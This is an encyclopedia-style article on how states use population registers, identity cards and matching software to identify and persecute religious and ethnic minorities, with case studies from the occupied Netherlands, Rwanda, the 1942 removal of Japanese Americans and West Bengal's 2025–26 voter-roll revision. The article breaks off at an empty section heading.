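# AI-enabled surveillance and targeting of religious and ethnic minorities

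## Persecution, identification and the terms used here

AI-enabled surveillance and targeting of religious and ethnic minorities is the use of software by states, or by groups acting for them, to identify members of a minority, watch them, and choose which of them to exclude, detain, expel or kill. The software ranges from programs that recognise faces in camera footage to ones that do little more than compare two lists of names. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines AI broadly enough to cover most of this software, as machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting their surroundings. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) used that definition in *From Democracies to Autocracies* to compare six systems, including a police platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, a welfare-fraud program in Amsterdam and a network of licence-plate cameras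 in the United States. They found that systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that help a state repress people, though in different combinations.

### From prejudice to organised persecution

Hating a group does not give a government anybody's address. To turn hostility into organised persecution, officials have to take five steps:

1. Define the group. They settle on a rule for who counts as a member, which might turn on ancestry, worship, language or place of birth.
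2. Identify its members. They apply the rule to the population and come away with particular people, not just a total.
3. Find them. They learn where each person lives or works, or where that person is right now.
4. Select those to act against. Few states can detain a whole people at once, so someone has to choose who comes first.
5. Act. They strike people off a voter roll, cut off their benefits, arrest them, deport them or kill them.

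Real campaigns do not always follow this order. Police at a checkpoint may stop a man before asking his religion or ethnicity, and a government can change its definition of the group during a campaign.

In an invented country of five million people, new rulers want to expel the Merrin, a religious minority of 40,000. The census gives their number and shows that most live in two provinces. But the Merrin have the same language and surnames as their neighbours, and identity cards don't record religion. The police can raid the Merrin temple in the capital once, but after that nobody will go there. They can pay informers, but some will denounce people they owe money to. Most Merrin therefore still live at home undisturbed, although the rulers loathe them. Then the education ministry hands over ten years of forms on which parents asked for a child to miss religious instruction, and the police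 compare the names with a phone company's customer list. The police can now identify Merrin families and find them, even though nobody's opinion of the Merrin has changed.

The kind of data matters as much as the amount. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a study of how states have misused population data, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) distinguish between totals for large areas, counts for very small areas, and records that tie a name or address to a group. Totals are useful for propaganda and general planning but usually of little help in field operations. A count for one small village may be enough to send soldiers there, but the same operation in a large city needs figures for each district or block. The most dangerous kind of data is a register, a list of named individuals that an authority keeps. During the wartime occupation of the Netherlands, foreign Jewish refugees died at a lower rate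 than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees had avoided registration.

Persecutors do not always need a register to find their victims, though. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Truth, Justice and Dignity* (2025) recounts how government forces and allied militias attacked the Fur, Zaghawa and Masalit peoples in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003 and 2004, razing their villages. When a group lives apart from everyone else, attackers can target it by location. Seltzer and Anderson concede that a state may go ahead with persecution even if safeguards keep it from getting the data, but they expect it to be less efficient, and some people to survive as a result.

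### Discrimination, persecution and genocide

Discrimination is the broadest of the three terms. It means treating people worse because of the group they belong to (direct discrimination), or applying the same rule to everyone when the rule hurts one group more and has no good justification (indirect discrimination). Both private parties, such as landlords, and government bodies, such as ministries, can discriminate. The usual remedy is a civil or administrative claim.

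Persecution is an international crime under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC). The article defines it as "the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights contrary to international law" because of the group's identity (International Criminal Court, 2021). It covers persecution on political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds, and on any others universally recognized as impermissible under international law.

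To convict someone of persecution, the court must also find that it was connected with another crime in the court's jurisdiction or with another act on the article's list, such as murder, torture, imprisonment or deportation. The persecution must also form part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on civilians, and the accused must have known of the attack. An "attack" here means a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit acts on that list, in line with the policy of a state or an organisation, and it need not involve soldiers or war.

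Much conduct that fits the core definition will never come before the ICC. China, India, Israel and the United States have not joined it. The court can hear cases only about crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizens, unless a non-member state accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers a situation to it.

Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, say only that digital surveillance might assist a campaign of persecution against an ethnic minority. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) went somewhat further towards treating surveillance as persecution in itself. It counted privacy, free expression and participation in public affairs among the rights that digital conduct can severely curtail, and gave the example of a campaign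 that includes mass electronic surveillance of every aspect of an ethnic and religious group's daily life. On the prosecutors' reading, it is no defence that domestic law allowed the surveillance or that the software worked as its designers intended.

The prosecutors issued the final policy on 3 December 2025, and it also addresses AI, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). This is the prosecutors' view of the law, which judges may not share. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* noted at the time that no publicly known ICC case focused on such crimes. Any defendant in such a case would be a human being because, as Wilmshurst and colleagues point out, the Rome Statute does not apply to companies or AI systems, only to the people who use them as tools. Those people may be developers and operators as well as commanders.

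Genocide is narrower than persecution. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. It lists five acts: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. The Convention does not cover political groups, although a few countries, including Ethiopia and Poland, have added them to their own laws.

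To be guilty of genocide, a person who commits one of the five acts must intend to destroy the group, "in whole or in part", and must choose the victims because they belong to it. For persecution, the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, looked for discriminatory intent. That is not enough for genocide, and the Case Matrix Network, which compiles international case law for lawyers, lists evidence of "mere discriminatory intent" as material that helps the defence. The UN tribunal for Rwanda held in 2003, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes in its digest of the case law, that "destroy" covers only physical or biological destruction. On that reading, a campaign to make a people give up its language and worship, however brutal, may well be persecution but is not genocide unless the people who run it also intend the group to die out. A genocide conviction does not require a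 large number of deaths.

The Rwanda tribunal also had to define the four kinds of group. Its first genocide judgment, as summarised by Crimes of War, described an ethnic group as people who share a language or culture, a religious group as people who share a faith or way of worshipping, a national group as people who share citizenship, and a racial group as people who share hereditary physical traits, often associated with a region. These legal definitions also indicate where a hostile official would look for members of each group. Language appears in speech and messages, worship in visits to particular buildings, citizenship in papers, and ancestry (very unreliably) in faces.

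In practice, the persecutor's idea of the group determines who suffers. In October 2025 the ICC convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia commander in Darfur, of crimes including persecution; he appealed the following month. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court describes a campaign against non-Arab groups whom the government perceived as sympathetic to rebels, in which the attackers singled out Fur men on ethnic, political and gender grounds at once. Mistakes about individuals also do little to help the accused. In a 2014 ruling excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, the ICTY's appeal judges held that attacks on Kosovo Albanians were still discriminatory even though Serbian forces had also hit people outside the group. A state whose software picks out some of the wrong people could expect little from arguing that these errors made its campaign non-discriminatory.

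### What the software does

A classifier is a program that assigns things to categories, as a spam filter does with email. Its developers usually start with examples that people have labelled, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match most of the labels. The program then gives each new item a score, and its operator chooses how high the score must be for the item to go into the category. The method is the same if the examples are surnames and the labels are religions. Group inference is estimating someone's ethnicity or religion from a name, face, accent or DNA. Its quality depends heavily on the labels, because a program trained on photographs that people labelled by guessing will reproduce their guesses.

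News reports often use "facial recognition" for three different tasks. Checking an identity means comparing one face with one stored picture, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it or a border gate does with a passport photo. A face search compares one face with a whole database to identify the person, who need not cooperate or even know. Sorting faces into groups is group inference, and a program can do it to passers-by without identifying anyone. A face search gives a person's name, but gives their ethnicity only if the database records it. Police who combine searching with sorting can get both name and ethnicity from one street camera.

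The output is often a flag, a mark on a person that prompts officials to investigate or act. Flags can come from fixed rules or from a risk score, which ranks people by how closely they resemble a profile of those the authority is looking for.

A false positive is a person whom the software wrongly flags or matches as someone it is meant to find, such as a woman whom police stop because her face resembles a suspect's. If operators lower the threshold for flagging, they will find more of the people they want but also get more false positives. The proportion of flags that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which is the share of people screened whom the system is meant to find. When the base rate is low, even software that seldom errs can flag more people wrongly than correctly, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little on its own.

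Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the system is meant to find. If software flags people for praying regularly, nearly every flag is a false positive when police are looking for terrorists, but the same flags are correct when police are looking for people who pray regularly. Critics often object that these systems are inaccurate. That objection is strong in the first case but dangerous to rely on in the second, where a more accurate system would lead police to detain more people.

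A proxy is a recorded fact, such as a name or a district, that stands in for ethnicity or religion, whether or not anyone intends it to. A database with no column for religion may still contain birthplaces, schools, home languages and fathers' names. Seltzer and Anderson found that states have mostly defined their targets by race, ethnicity, religion, mother tongue, and country of birth or ancestry. But they also found that some states targeted people for living in cities, having advanced education or being able to read, so someone designing a form cannot be certain which of its fields a later government will use to identify targets.

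### Aimed and unaimed harm

A tool can harm a minority because someone aimed it at the group or because neutral rules affect that group more heavily. Sania and colleagues describe both. In Xinjiang the targeting is deliberate, and the police platform takes in feeds from cameras whose software tries to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In Amsterdam the city wanted to detect welfare fraud, but developers testing its program, SlimmeCheck, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people without Dutch citizenship. A requirement that voters' records match an older list, like the one in the Indian state of West Bengal, also names no group, but it can affect one group more if that group's names have several accepted spellings or its older documents are poor.

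Harm that is not aimed at a minority may amount to indirect discrimination, but it is not persecution under the Rome Statute, which requires intent. Officials may adopt the same neutral rule without considering the minority, keep it after learning of its effect, or choose it because of whom it would harm. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart for a long time.

The two sides are therefore often arguing about intent. Governments seldom announce a discriminatory purpose. Four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared had an explicit public safety or law enforcement justification, and an official who believes in that purpose will offer the same justification as one who is using it as cover. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that judges may infer intent from circumstantial evidence even for genocide, where the required intent is hardest to prove, and that a social media campaign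 against the group could be part of that evidence.

The design and use of software can also provide evidence of discriminatory intent. A field for ethnicity, or a category that exists only to pick out one people, is hard to explain as an accident. So is a decision to keep using a tool after tests have shown whom it harms. Amsterdam, by contrast, dismantled SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits.

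## Censuses, registers and identity cards in earlier persecutions

States sorted people by faith and ancestry long before they had computers. Historians have studied a few of these cases closely enough to test whether good records make persecution easier, and Seltzer and Anderson argue that they do. They collected ten cases in which officials used population data for forced migration, internment or genocide, or tried to extend a data system when such misuse was highly likely. Six are from the Holocaust, and the others are the removal of American Indians, the internment of Japanese Americans, Stalin's forced migrations and the genocide in Rwanda.

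Most statisticians would agree that they must not give an army or a police force confidential records that name people, but they have generally denied responsibility for what others do with published totals. Counts for very small areas fall somewhere in between. Seltzer and Anderson add another kind of help that also falls in between, in which a statistical agency lends the persecutors its staff and expertise.

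In 1884 officials on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona counted the people living there, wrote their names in books and gave each of them a brass tag. The tag's shape stood for the tribe, a letter for the band and a number for the individual. A later memoir describes how an officer looking for deer poachers walked silently down a line of men, read their tags and picked out the ones he wanted. The books held the facts about each person, and the tag linked the person to that entry, as an identity card does.

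### Counting by the block: Japanese Americans in 1942

The US government relied largely on census tables and maps to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942. The 1940 census had recorded everyone's race. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January it gave the military a count of Japanese Americans in each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. It also supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal.

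Population counts were enough because the army meant to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry and did not have to choose among them. Once it knew where they lived and how many to expect, it could post orders in the streets telling them to report. The same data would have been much less useful to a government that wanted only some members of a group, or whose targets could pass for their neighbours.

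Whether the bureau also handed over names was long disputed. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that it had, but they found that its director had been willing to let defence officials check confidential records on individuals before Congress changed the law. In 2007 they reported that the bureau had given the Secret Service names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943. The army had already removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast by then, so the finding bears more on the bureau's conduct than on how the removal came about.

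### The Dutch register, step by step

Comparing places where similar persecutors had different population records is more useful than collecting cases of misuse, which cannot show how many registers never hurt anyone or how often persecutors manage without one. German-occupied western Europe comes closest to allowing such a comparison.

By 1940 the Netherlands had one of the most complete population registers anywhere. Dutch officials had built it for administration and research, and in 1938 the head of the national statistics bureau described a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". Municipal registers commonly included religion, but the Nazis defined Jews by ancestry, so in January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Austrian Nazi who ran the occupation, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register.

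The forms asked for the religion of the person, their spouse and their grandparents. Croes (2006) recounts in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that 160,820 people registered, and that the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as full Jews because they had three or four Jewish grandparents. Hardly anyone refused to register, and Tammes (2017) points out in *Surviving the Holocaust* that people had little reason to, since the authorities usually had their religion on file already and nobody could foresee what would follow. On a surviving list of Amsterdam's registered Jews, about 92 percent belonged to a Jewish congregation. The old register alone could probably have identified most of them. The new forms added those who had left Judaism or converted, whom a search by religion would have missed.

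In Amsterdam, clerks compared the completed forms with the population register, wrote a "J" on each matching card and attached a clip to it. The forms then went to the national inspectorate of registries in The Hague, headed by J. L. Lentz, a highly regarded specialist. His office used them to make two copies of a card catalogue of Jews. One copy was for the German agency that chose whom to send to Westerbork, the transit camp from which trains left for the death camps. Seltzer and Anderson think that officials like Lentz acted more from professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism than from ideology.

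The catalogue took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans controlled the Jewish population. The German security police would not wait for it, and from January 1941 they ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish inhabitants. In 1942 they demanded new lists, although mayors already had to report any changes.

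In July 1941 the authorities introduced an identity card for everyone aged 15 or over, and in January 1942 they began marking Jews' cards with a large black "J". Police could use the register to look up who lived at an address, and the card also let them identify a Jew on a train or in the street. The first deportation train left Westerbork in July 1942. Officials summoned people by name, but from September about half of those summoned in Amsterdam did not report.

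### Why so many more died than in Belgium or France

The Germans and their collaborators killed about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a far higher share than in Belgium or France. The figures below come from Griffioen and Zeller's essay *The Netherlands*, written for the Anne Frank House.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
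| Killed | 104,000 | more than 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Share killed | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Immigrants and refugees among Jews | about 15% | more than 90% | about 50% |
| Deportees whom the country's own police arrested | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |

Comparing the Netherlands with Belgium and France seems at first to support the case against registers. Belgians and French people had a tradition of evading the authorities, and their countries' population registers were less efficient than the Dutch one. The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom, as summarised by Croes, gave most weight to the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards.

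Yet the three countries also differed in many other ways. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* explains that Germany put Belgium and northern France under generals because it wanted them as a base for invading Britain. In the Netherlands it set up a civilian administration dominated by the SS and the Nazi Party. Griffioen and Zeller think this difference mattered most, and their essay does not mention the register among the causes. They argue that the German police in the Netherlands controlled the deportations almost alone and could therefore rely on deception. The police issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, then cancelled them one by one, so many people waited at home instead of hiding. In Belgium the German police carried out violent raids from the start, and the Jews who escaped them quickly went underground. Many had already fled persecution in eastern Europe and knew what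 was coming.

The behaviour of local police only partly explains why the share of Jews who died differed between the Netherlands, Belgium and France. French police arrested by far the largest share of deportees, yet France had the lowest death rate of the three. Griffioen and Zeller think greater police involvement in the Netherlands partly explains why its death rate was higher than Belgium's. The French government's cooperation helped the Germans at first, but from October 1942 the government refused to continue mass arrests, mainly because of church protests.

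Historians also disagree about when Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding and how many were caught. Griffioen and Zeller say that Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, by which time the Germans had deported most Jews. Croes replies that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands hid, roughly as many as in Belgium, and that many of them did so from the summer of 1942. In his view, the two countries differed in how many people in hiding the police and their helpers caught, which was at least 12,000 in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium. Griffioen and Zeller think 12,000 is too high, because it probably includes people the police arrested for breaking a curfew or travelling without a permit. They estimate that about a third of those in hiding were caught.

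On either estimate, thousands of people were no longer at the addresses the Germans had on file for them. Finding them took informers, searches and money. The Henneicke Column, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, caught about 8,370 Jews in Amsterdam, some of them in hiding, for a bounty.

### One register, very different towns

A comparison of only three countries that differ in so many ways cannot isolate the effect of the register. Croes and Tammes therefore calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities within the Netherlands by matching lists the municipalities had made for the Germans against a memorial book of the dead. In Winschoten, in the north, 12 percent of 430 Jewish residents survived, compared with 64 percent of 326 in Tilburg, in the south. The rate was 25 percent in Amsterdam, 24 percent in Rotterdam and 46 percent in the city of Utrecht.

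Because the authorities registered Jews in the same way throughout the Netherlands, Croes concludes that registration did not doom people but "could at best make the persecution easier to execute". Uniform registration cannot explain differences between towns, but it may still have raised the death rate in all of them. Even in Zeeland, the province where Jews fared best, 56 percent survived, compared with an average of about 60 percent in Belgium. The register may be one reason the whole country was more dangerous, and the German police's freedom to act may be another.

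The factors that correlated with survival were mostly local. In the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German, and more survived where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity. Having a pro-German mayor made no measurable difference. Survival rates were also higher in towns where Christians voted more faithfully for their churches' parties, which Croes used as a measure of obedience to test the popular idea that the Dutch were too obedient.

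Being a local religious minority may have mattered more than being Catholic in whether a community helped Jews. Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, mapped data on 93 percent of Dutch Jews and found that those living near a church of the local religious minority were more likely to evade deportation. In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019), he added Belgium and found that Catholics helped Jews more in Protestant areas, and Protestants more in Catholic ones. These are correlations, though archival work and post-war testimonies also support the book's argument. According to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014), people hunting Jews in hiding caught about 10 percent of those in Limburg, a province in the far south, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate.

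Even people on the same city's list had very different chances of survival. Tammes followed almost 77,000 registered Jews in Amsterdam and estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. His reference group, mainly young Dutch-born women without a job, had an estimated 24 percent chance of surviving. The estimate was 13 percent for otherwise similar people with unskilled jobs, 37 percent for those with senior managerial or professional jobs, and 63 percent for those married to non-Jews. Jews married to non-Jews had a better chance partly because the Germans exempted many of them from deportation and partly because non-Jewish relatives could help.

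Tammes's results also weaken Seltzer and Anderson's view that foreign refugees fared better than Dutch Jews because they had avoided registration. Everyone in Tammes's study was registered, yet the foreign-born had an estimated 34 percent chance of survival, against 24 percent for comparable people born in the Netherlands. The foreign-born may have understood the danger sooner, or German Jews among them may have had better access to exemptions. Some refugees surely did stay off the register, but that isn't needed to explain the gap.

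### Punch cards and the limits of paper

The best-known claim about technology and the Holocaust comes from the journalist Edwin Black. His *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) argued that the American company IBM, through its German subsidiary, knowingly supplied the punch-card machines that the Nazis used to identify Jews. These machines counted and sorted cards on which holes in set positions stood for facts about a person. Black also attributed much of the difference between Jewish death rates in the Netherlands and France to how well punch-card systems worked in each country.

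Black's argument is most plausible for Germany itself. The 1939 census asked about "race" as the Nuremberg Laws defined it, and the government used the subsidiary's Hollerith machines to process census data. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, which rejects such claims without naming Black, accepts that the machines were used this way and could have given the government the number of Jews in a particular city. But a city total would have been of little use to police trying to arrest particular people. To find them, according to the museum, the Germans and their collaborators used paper records and local knowledge: membership lists of Jewish communities, church registers for people who had converted, tax and police files, and neighbours who pointed out where Jews lived.

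The museum's broadest objection is that about 4.5 million of the 6 million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, where Hollerith machines were scarce and many Jews lived in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to find. The machines reached the headquarters of the concentration camp system in 1942, but administrators there used them to manage prisoners' labour, for example to find out which camps had tailors.

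This is a strong answer to the idea that the Holocaust depended on IBM, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that data processing helped in countries where Jews lived scattered among everybody else, as in much of western Europe. Even there, the Dutch case counts against Black, because it shows that good lists could be made without good machines. The deportation agency received a catalogue that clerks and typists had copied from forms.

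Paper records were slow to make and slow to use. Frohman (2020), in *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945*, argues that paper storage and the processing methods of the time limited what the civil administration and the police could do with registry data. He objects to treating the German registers, including the wartime national register (the Volkskartei), mainly as instruments of the Holocaust, because the registers had a much longer history in ordinary administration.

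The Amsterdam clips illustrate his point. Clerks who file cards by surname can find a named person quickly, but to find everyone of one religion they must search every drawer. Once they had clipped the marked cards, the result stayed visible and they didn't have to repeat the search. To give a second office the same result, someone had to type it out again, and each copy began to go out of date as people moved, married or died. A database can repeat the search in seconds and show the current result to many offices at once.

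Copies also protected registers from sabotage. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance disguised themselves as policemen and set fire to the Amsterdam population registry. They destroyed only part of it, the Germans had their own lists, and deportations had been under way for eight months. Sabotage from within is harder to establish. Black portrays René Carmille, the head of France's wartime statistical service, as a resister who kept his machines from being used to identify Jews. Seltzer and Anderson place him among the officials whose plans for new data collection put vulnerable people at further risk.

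### Rwanda: the card at the roadblock

In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda began entering Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in the identity booklets that people carried, and the independent republic kept the entry on its identity cards. In *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?*, a study of these cards, Piton (2019) warns against interpreting the colonial booklets in light of the genocide, as race was one detail among many in them. The entry had a more direct use after independence, because the government set quotas that limited Tutsi access to schools and jobs.

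A population register supported the identity cards. Each commune, the local unit of government, sent the prefecture and the capital monthly statistics by ethnicity and annual lists of its population. Seltzer and Anderson say that the killers used information from this system to plan and carry out the genocide, but that its precise role was still unclear in 2001.

The genocide began in April 1994, and in barely three months the killers murdered between 800,000 and a million people. Where they already had a list of names, they used identity cards to confirm that they had the right person. A UN officer later testified that, according to witnesses, gendarmes at a church in the Gikondo district of Kigali took the adults' cards and compared them with a list before militiamen came in and killed the people inside. At roadblocks, which often stood only a few hundred metres apart, the guards needed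 no list because they could read the ethnic entry on the card of anyone who came along.

A false entry on an identity card could save a life. One Tutsi woman had obtained a Hutu card in 1979. Killers took her to the edge of a pit four times, and each time she showed the card and lived. A hotel worker in Butare had a card on which an official had mistakenly lightly crossed out "Tutsi" as well as "Hutu". He darkened the line through "Tutsi", and the altered card saved him. He said it worked only because he came from elsewhere and nobody in Butare knew him.

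Some officials tried to help Tutsi by falsifying their identity cards. Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi survivor, told a Paris court in 2018 that before the genocide a clerk he played football with had written "Hutu" on his new card, saying it would be useful one day. The mayor, who knew Ryaka's family and had to sign the card, fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a card with "Tutsi" on it.

The organisers of the genocide in Rwanda knew that some Tutsi had identity cards listing them as Hutu, and this worried them. Extremist newspapers had insisted for years that most Tutsi had changed their papers, and one put the share at 85 percent. By mid-April 1994, officials in the northern prefecture of Ruhengeri were saying that identity cards were no longer a sufficient check because the enemy had stolen some. Other officials told guards at roadblocks to reject cards issued after 6 April and to question people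 about their home district and the names of its officials. On some valid cards, a clerk had written "RP", for the population register. Guards mistook this for the initials of the rebel army, the RPF, and killed some of the holders.

So the killers looked for other signs. They judged people by height, skin colour and nose shape, and threatened or killed Hutu who carried Hutu cards. A broadcaster on the extremist station RTLM complained that at this rate Hutu would end up exterminating one another, and told listeners to take doubtful cases to a local official. Asking neighbours was a more reliable way to identify Tutsi. In a case that Piton takes from the political scientist Timothy Longman, a young woman called Claudette had a Hutu card and had lived as a Hutu all her life. When rumours spread in 1994 that her family was really Tutsi, a delegation went to her father's home region and learned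 that people there had known her grandfather as a Tutsi. The killers then murdered her father and grandfather.

Most of the broadcasts in which Piton finds this distrust date from May and June, after the largest massacres, when the remaining Tutsi were mostly isolated or in hiding and the government was losing the war. The broadcasts also record what officials and journalists told the killers to do, which may differ from what guards did on an ordinary day in April. Cards may well have settled most cases without argument. Killers who doubted a card still turned to the state, through the mayor or the register, or asked the neighbours. Purdeková (2016), in *“Mundane Sights” of Power*, treats the identity card and *nyumbakumi*, a system of neighbourhood monitoring, as parts of the same long tradition of surveillance in Rwanda. Both outlasted the genocide, although the new government took ethnicity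 off the card.

On 18 June 1994 Tharcisse Renzaho, the prefect of Kigali, asked on the radio whether it was worth deleting the ethnic entry from identity cards. He thought it would achieve nothing, because officials could look in the population registers. He added that where the war had destroyed the registers, Rwandans knew their neighbours well enough to tell who belonged to which group.

Renzaho had an obvious motive to sound certain, but the other cases largely support his claim. A card or register makes identification much faster, especially among strangers, and in a city like Amsterdam no group of informers could have named nearly 80,000 people in a few months. But in much of eastern Europe, the Germans could find whole Jewish communities without a register. In the Netherlands, where they had a nearly complete one, they still had to search for people who had left their registered addresses,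 and thousands of them survived.

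## Matching records to decide who belongs on a register

The Amsterdam clerks who marked the cards of Jews had to compare two sets of paper records by hand. Software can now do this record matching, which means deciding whether entries in two lists refer to the same person or family. Governments mostly use it for routine tasks, such as removing the dead from a pension list. It becomes dangerous to a minority when officials treat a failed match as a reason to doubt that someone belongs on the list. That person must then prove that they do, even if the mistake is in the state's own records.

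### How one name becomes two

To match a living person to an old paper list, staff scan the pages and a program reads the characters in the images. If the old and new records are in different scripts, another program converts the names into a common alphabet. The matching program then compares names, ages and family links, and a rule determines which differences it flags. If the first program misreads a letter, the resulting mismatch can look like a contradiction in what the person told the authorities.

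Salma, an invented voter, has a father who is on an Indian voter list from 2002. The clerk wrote his name in Bengali and shortened "Sheikh", a common Muslim title, as people often do. Software turns the entry into "Sk Rohim" in English letters, but on her new form Salma writes "Sheikh Rahim", as it appears in her father's passport.

A common way to compare two names is to count the letters added, removed or changed to turn one into the other. For Salma's father, it takes five changes in a name of 12 characters, counting the space, so the two spellings are 58 percent alike. "Sk Rahim" and "Sk Karim" are different men, but their names differ by only two characters in eight and are 75 percent alike. Moving the threshold does not solve this, because a program lenient enough to accept Salma's father would also accept the wrong man, and a stricter one flags Salma. Asking a neighbour would mostly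 solve it, and so would a table that lists "Sk" and "Sheikh" as the same word.

### The voter roll in West Bengal

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India announced a Special Intensive Revision of the electoral roll. The reasons it gave included migration, unreported deaths and illegal immigrants on the roll. The revision began in the state of Bihar and then expanded to 12 more states and territories. One was West Bengal, which borders Bangladesh, is about 27 percent Muslim, and was due to elect a new state assembly in April 2026.

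Voters had to link themselves or a relative to the roll from about two decades earlier, which in West Bengal dated from 2002. The Commission called this "mapping" and said that people who passed would not need to show documents. About 3 million voters in the state could not be linked. Muslims passed this stage at high rates. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that only 2.0 percent of voters in Murshidabad and 1.8 percent in Malda, both Muslim-majority districts, were unmapped. The figure was nearly 10 percent in areas dominated by the Matuas, a Hindu community with many families from what is now Bangladesh.

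Weeks before it published the draft rolls, the Commission switched on another check, which looked for "logical discrepancies" in the links that voters had already made. The Reporters’ Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, found that the software flagged a voter if any of five things was true:

1. More than six voters had linked themselves to the same person on the old roll.
2. The age gap between the voter and a parent was under 15 or over 45 years.
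3. A grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter.
4. The name of the relative did not match the entry on the old roll.
5. The voter's recorded gender did not fit their name.

The Hitavada's *SIR in WB should be transparent* (2026) gives 50 years as the upper limit for the age gap between a voter and a parent. The Commission published no manual that would settle what the limit was, and in at least one state it kept adjusting the software during the revision.

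The Straits Times (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had criticised the use of opaque artificial intelligence software. But the five rules are fixed tests written by people, which the software applied to machine-read records. Programs that recognise characters or convert scripts usually learn from examples, so machine learning may have caused some of the errors, but no program had learned from past cases how to identify suspicious voters. Fixed rules can be read, debated and changed quickly if the authority is willing to publish them.

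In mid-December 2025 the software flagged 13.1 million of West Bengal's voters, or 17 percent. Nobody had properly tested whether it could read the old rolls. "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate," a senior election official told the Reporters' Collective. Amartya Sen, the Nobel laureate in economics, received a notice because the database showed his mother as less than 15 years older than him. According to The Wire, the software had probably mistaken the Bengali numeral 4 for an English 8, which it resembles.

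Mismatched names caused most of the flags. When 13.4 million voters had been flagged, The Wire counted 8.5 million whose father's name did not match, 2.36 million who shared a relative with too many others, 1.29 million with a gender mismatch, 1.08 million with a parent less than 15 years older and 1.93 million with some other problem with their age. These figures add up to more than 15 million, so some voters must have been flagged for more than one reason.

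### From flag to deletion

A flag led to a notice summoning the voter to a hearing, not to immediate removal from the roll. By law, an electoral registration officer, the official responsible for the roll in each constituency, decides whether to issue a notice. The Commission assured the Supreme Court that no notices were generated automatically and that officers signed them after "application of mind". The Reporters' Collective spoke to two of these officers, who with a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. At that rate, four people working ten hours a day would have had at most 36 seconds for each notice.

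Lower-level officials could have resolved many of the flags on the spot. One booth-level officer, whose job is to know the voters around a single polling station, thought half the people summoned in his area need not have come. Another sent notices to everyone flagged, even those flagged over a single syllable, because he was afraid of making a mistake. The Commission had given them no written standard for clearing a voter, so the safest choice for an official was to pass doubtful cases on.

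On 19 January 2026 the Supreme Court told the Commission to display the names of the 12.5 million voters flagged by then and to let them submit documents, as News On AIR's *SC directs ECI to display names of voters under logical discrepancies* (2026) reported. On 20 February it transferred the undecided cases from the registration officers to serving and retired judges. The Supreme Court of India's *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026) explains that the state government and the Commission no longer trusted each other, and that the judges were to finish in a week or ten days.

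West Bengal's "final" electoral roll of 28 February still marked 6.01 million people as "under adjudication", according to Article 14's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters*. They could not vote until a judge cleared them. The Week's *How electoral roll revisions are changing political equations in West Bengal* (2026) reported that by mid-April the judges had decided nearly all the cases and declared about 45 percent of these voters, or 2.7 million people, invalid. Officials had already removed another 6.4 million, mostly for being listed as dead, absent, moved or registered twice.

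The share of voters the judges removed from the register varied widely between constituencies. In Bhabanipur, a constituency in Kolkata, they removed 3,875 of 14,113 people, or 27 percent, according to Scroll's *Bengal SIR*. In Nakashipara, they removed 92.5 percent of 23,666 people, The Wire reported. Voters' papers are unlikely to have differed that much between two constituencies in one state, so the judges were probably applying different standards.

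### Counting Muslims among the voters under adjudication

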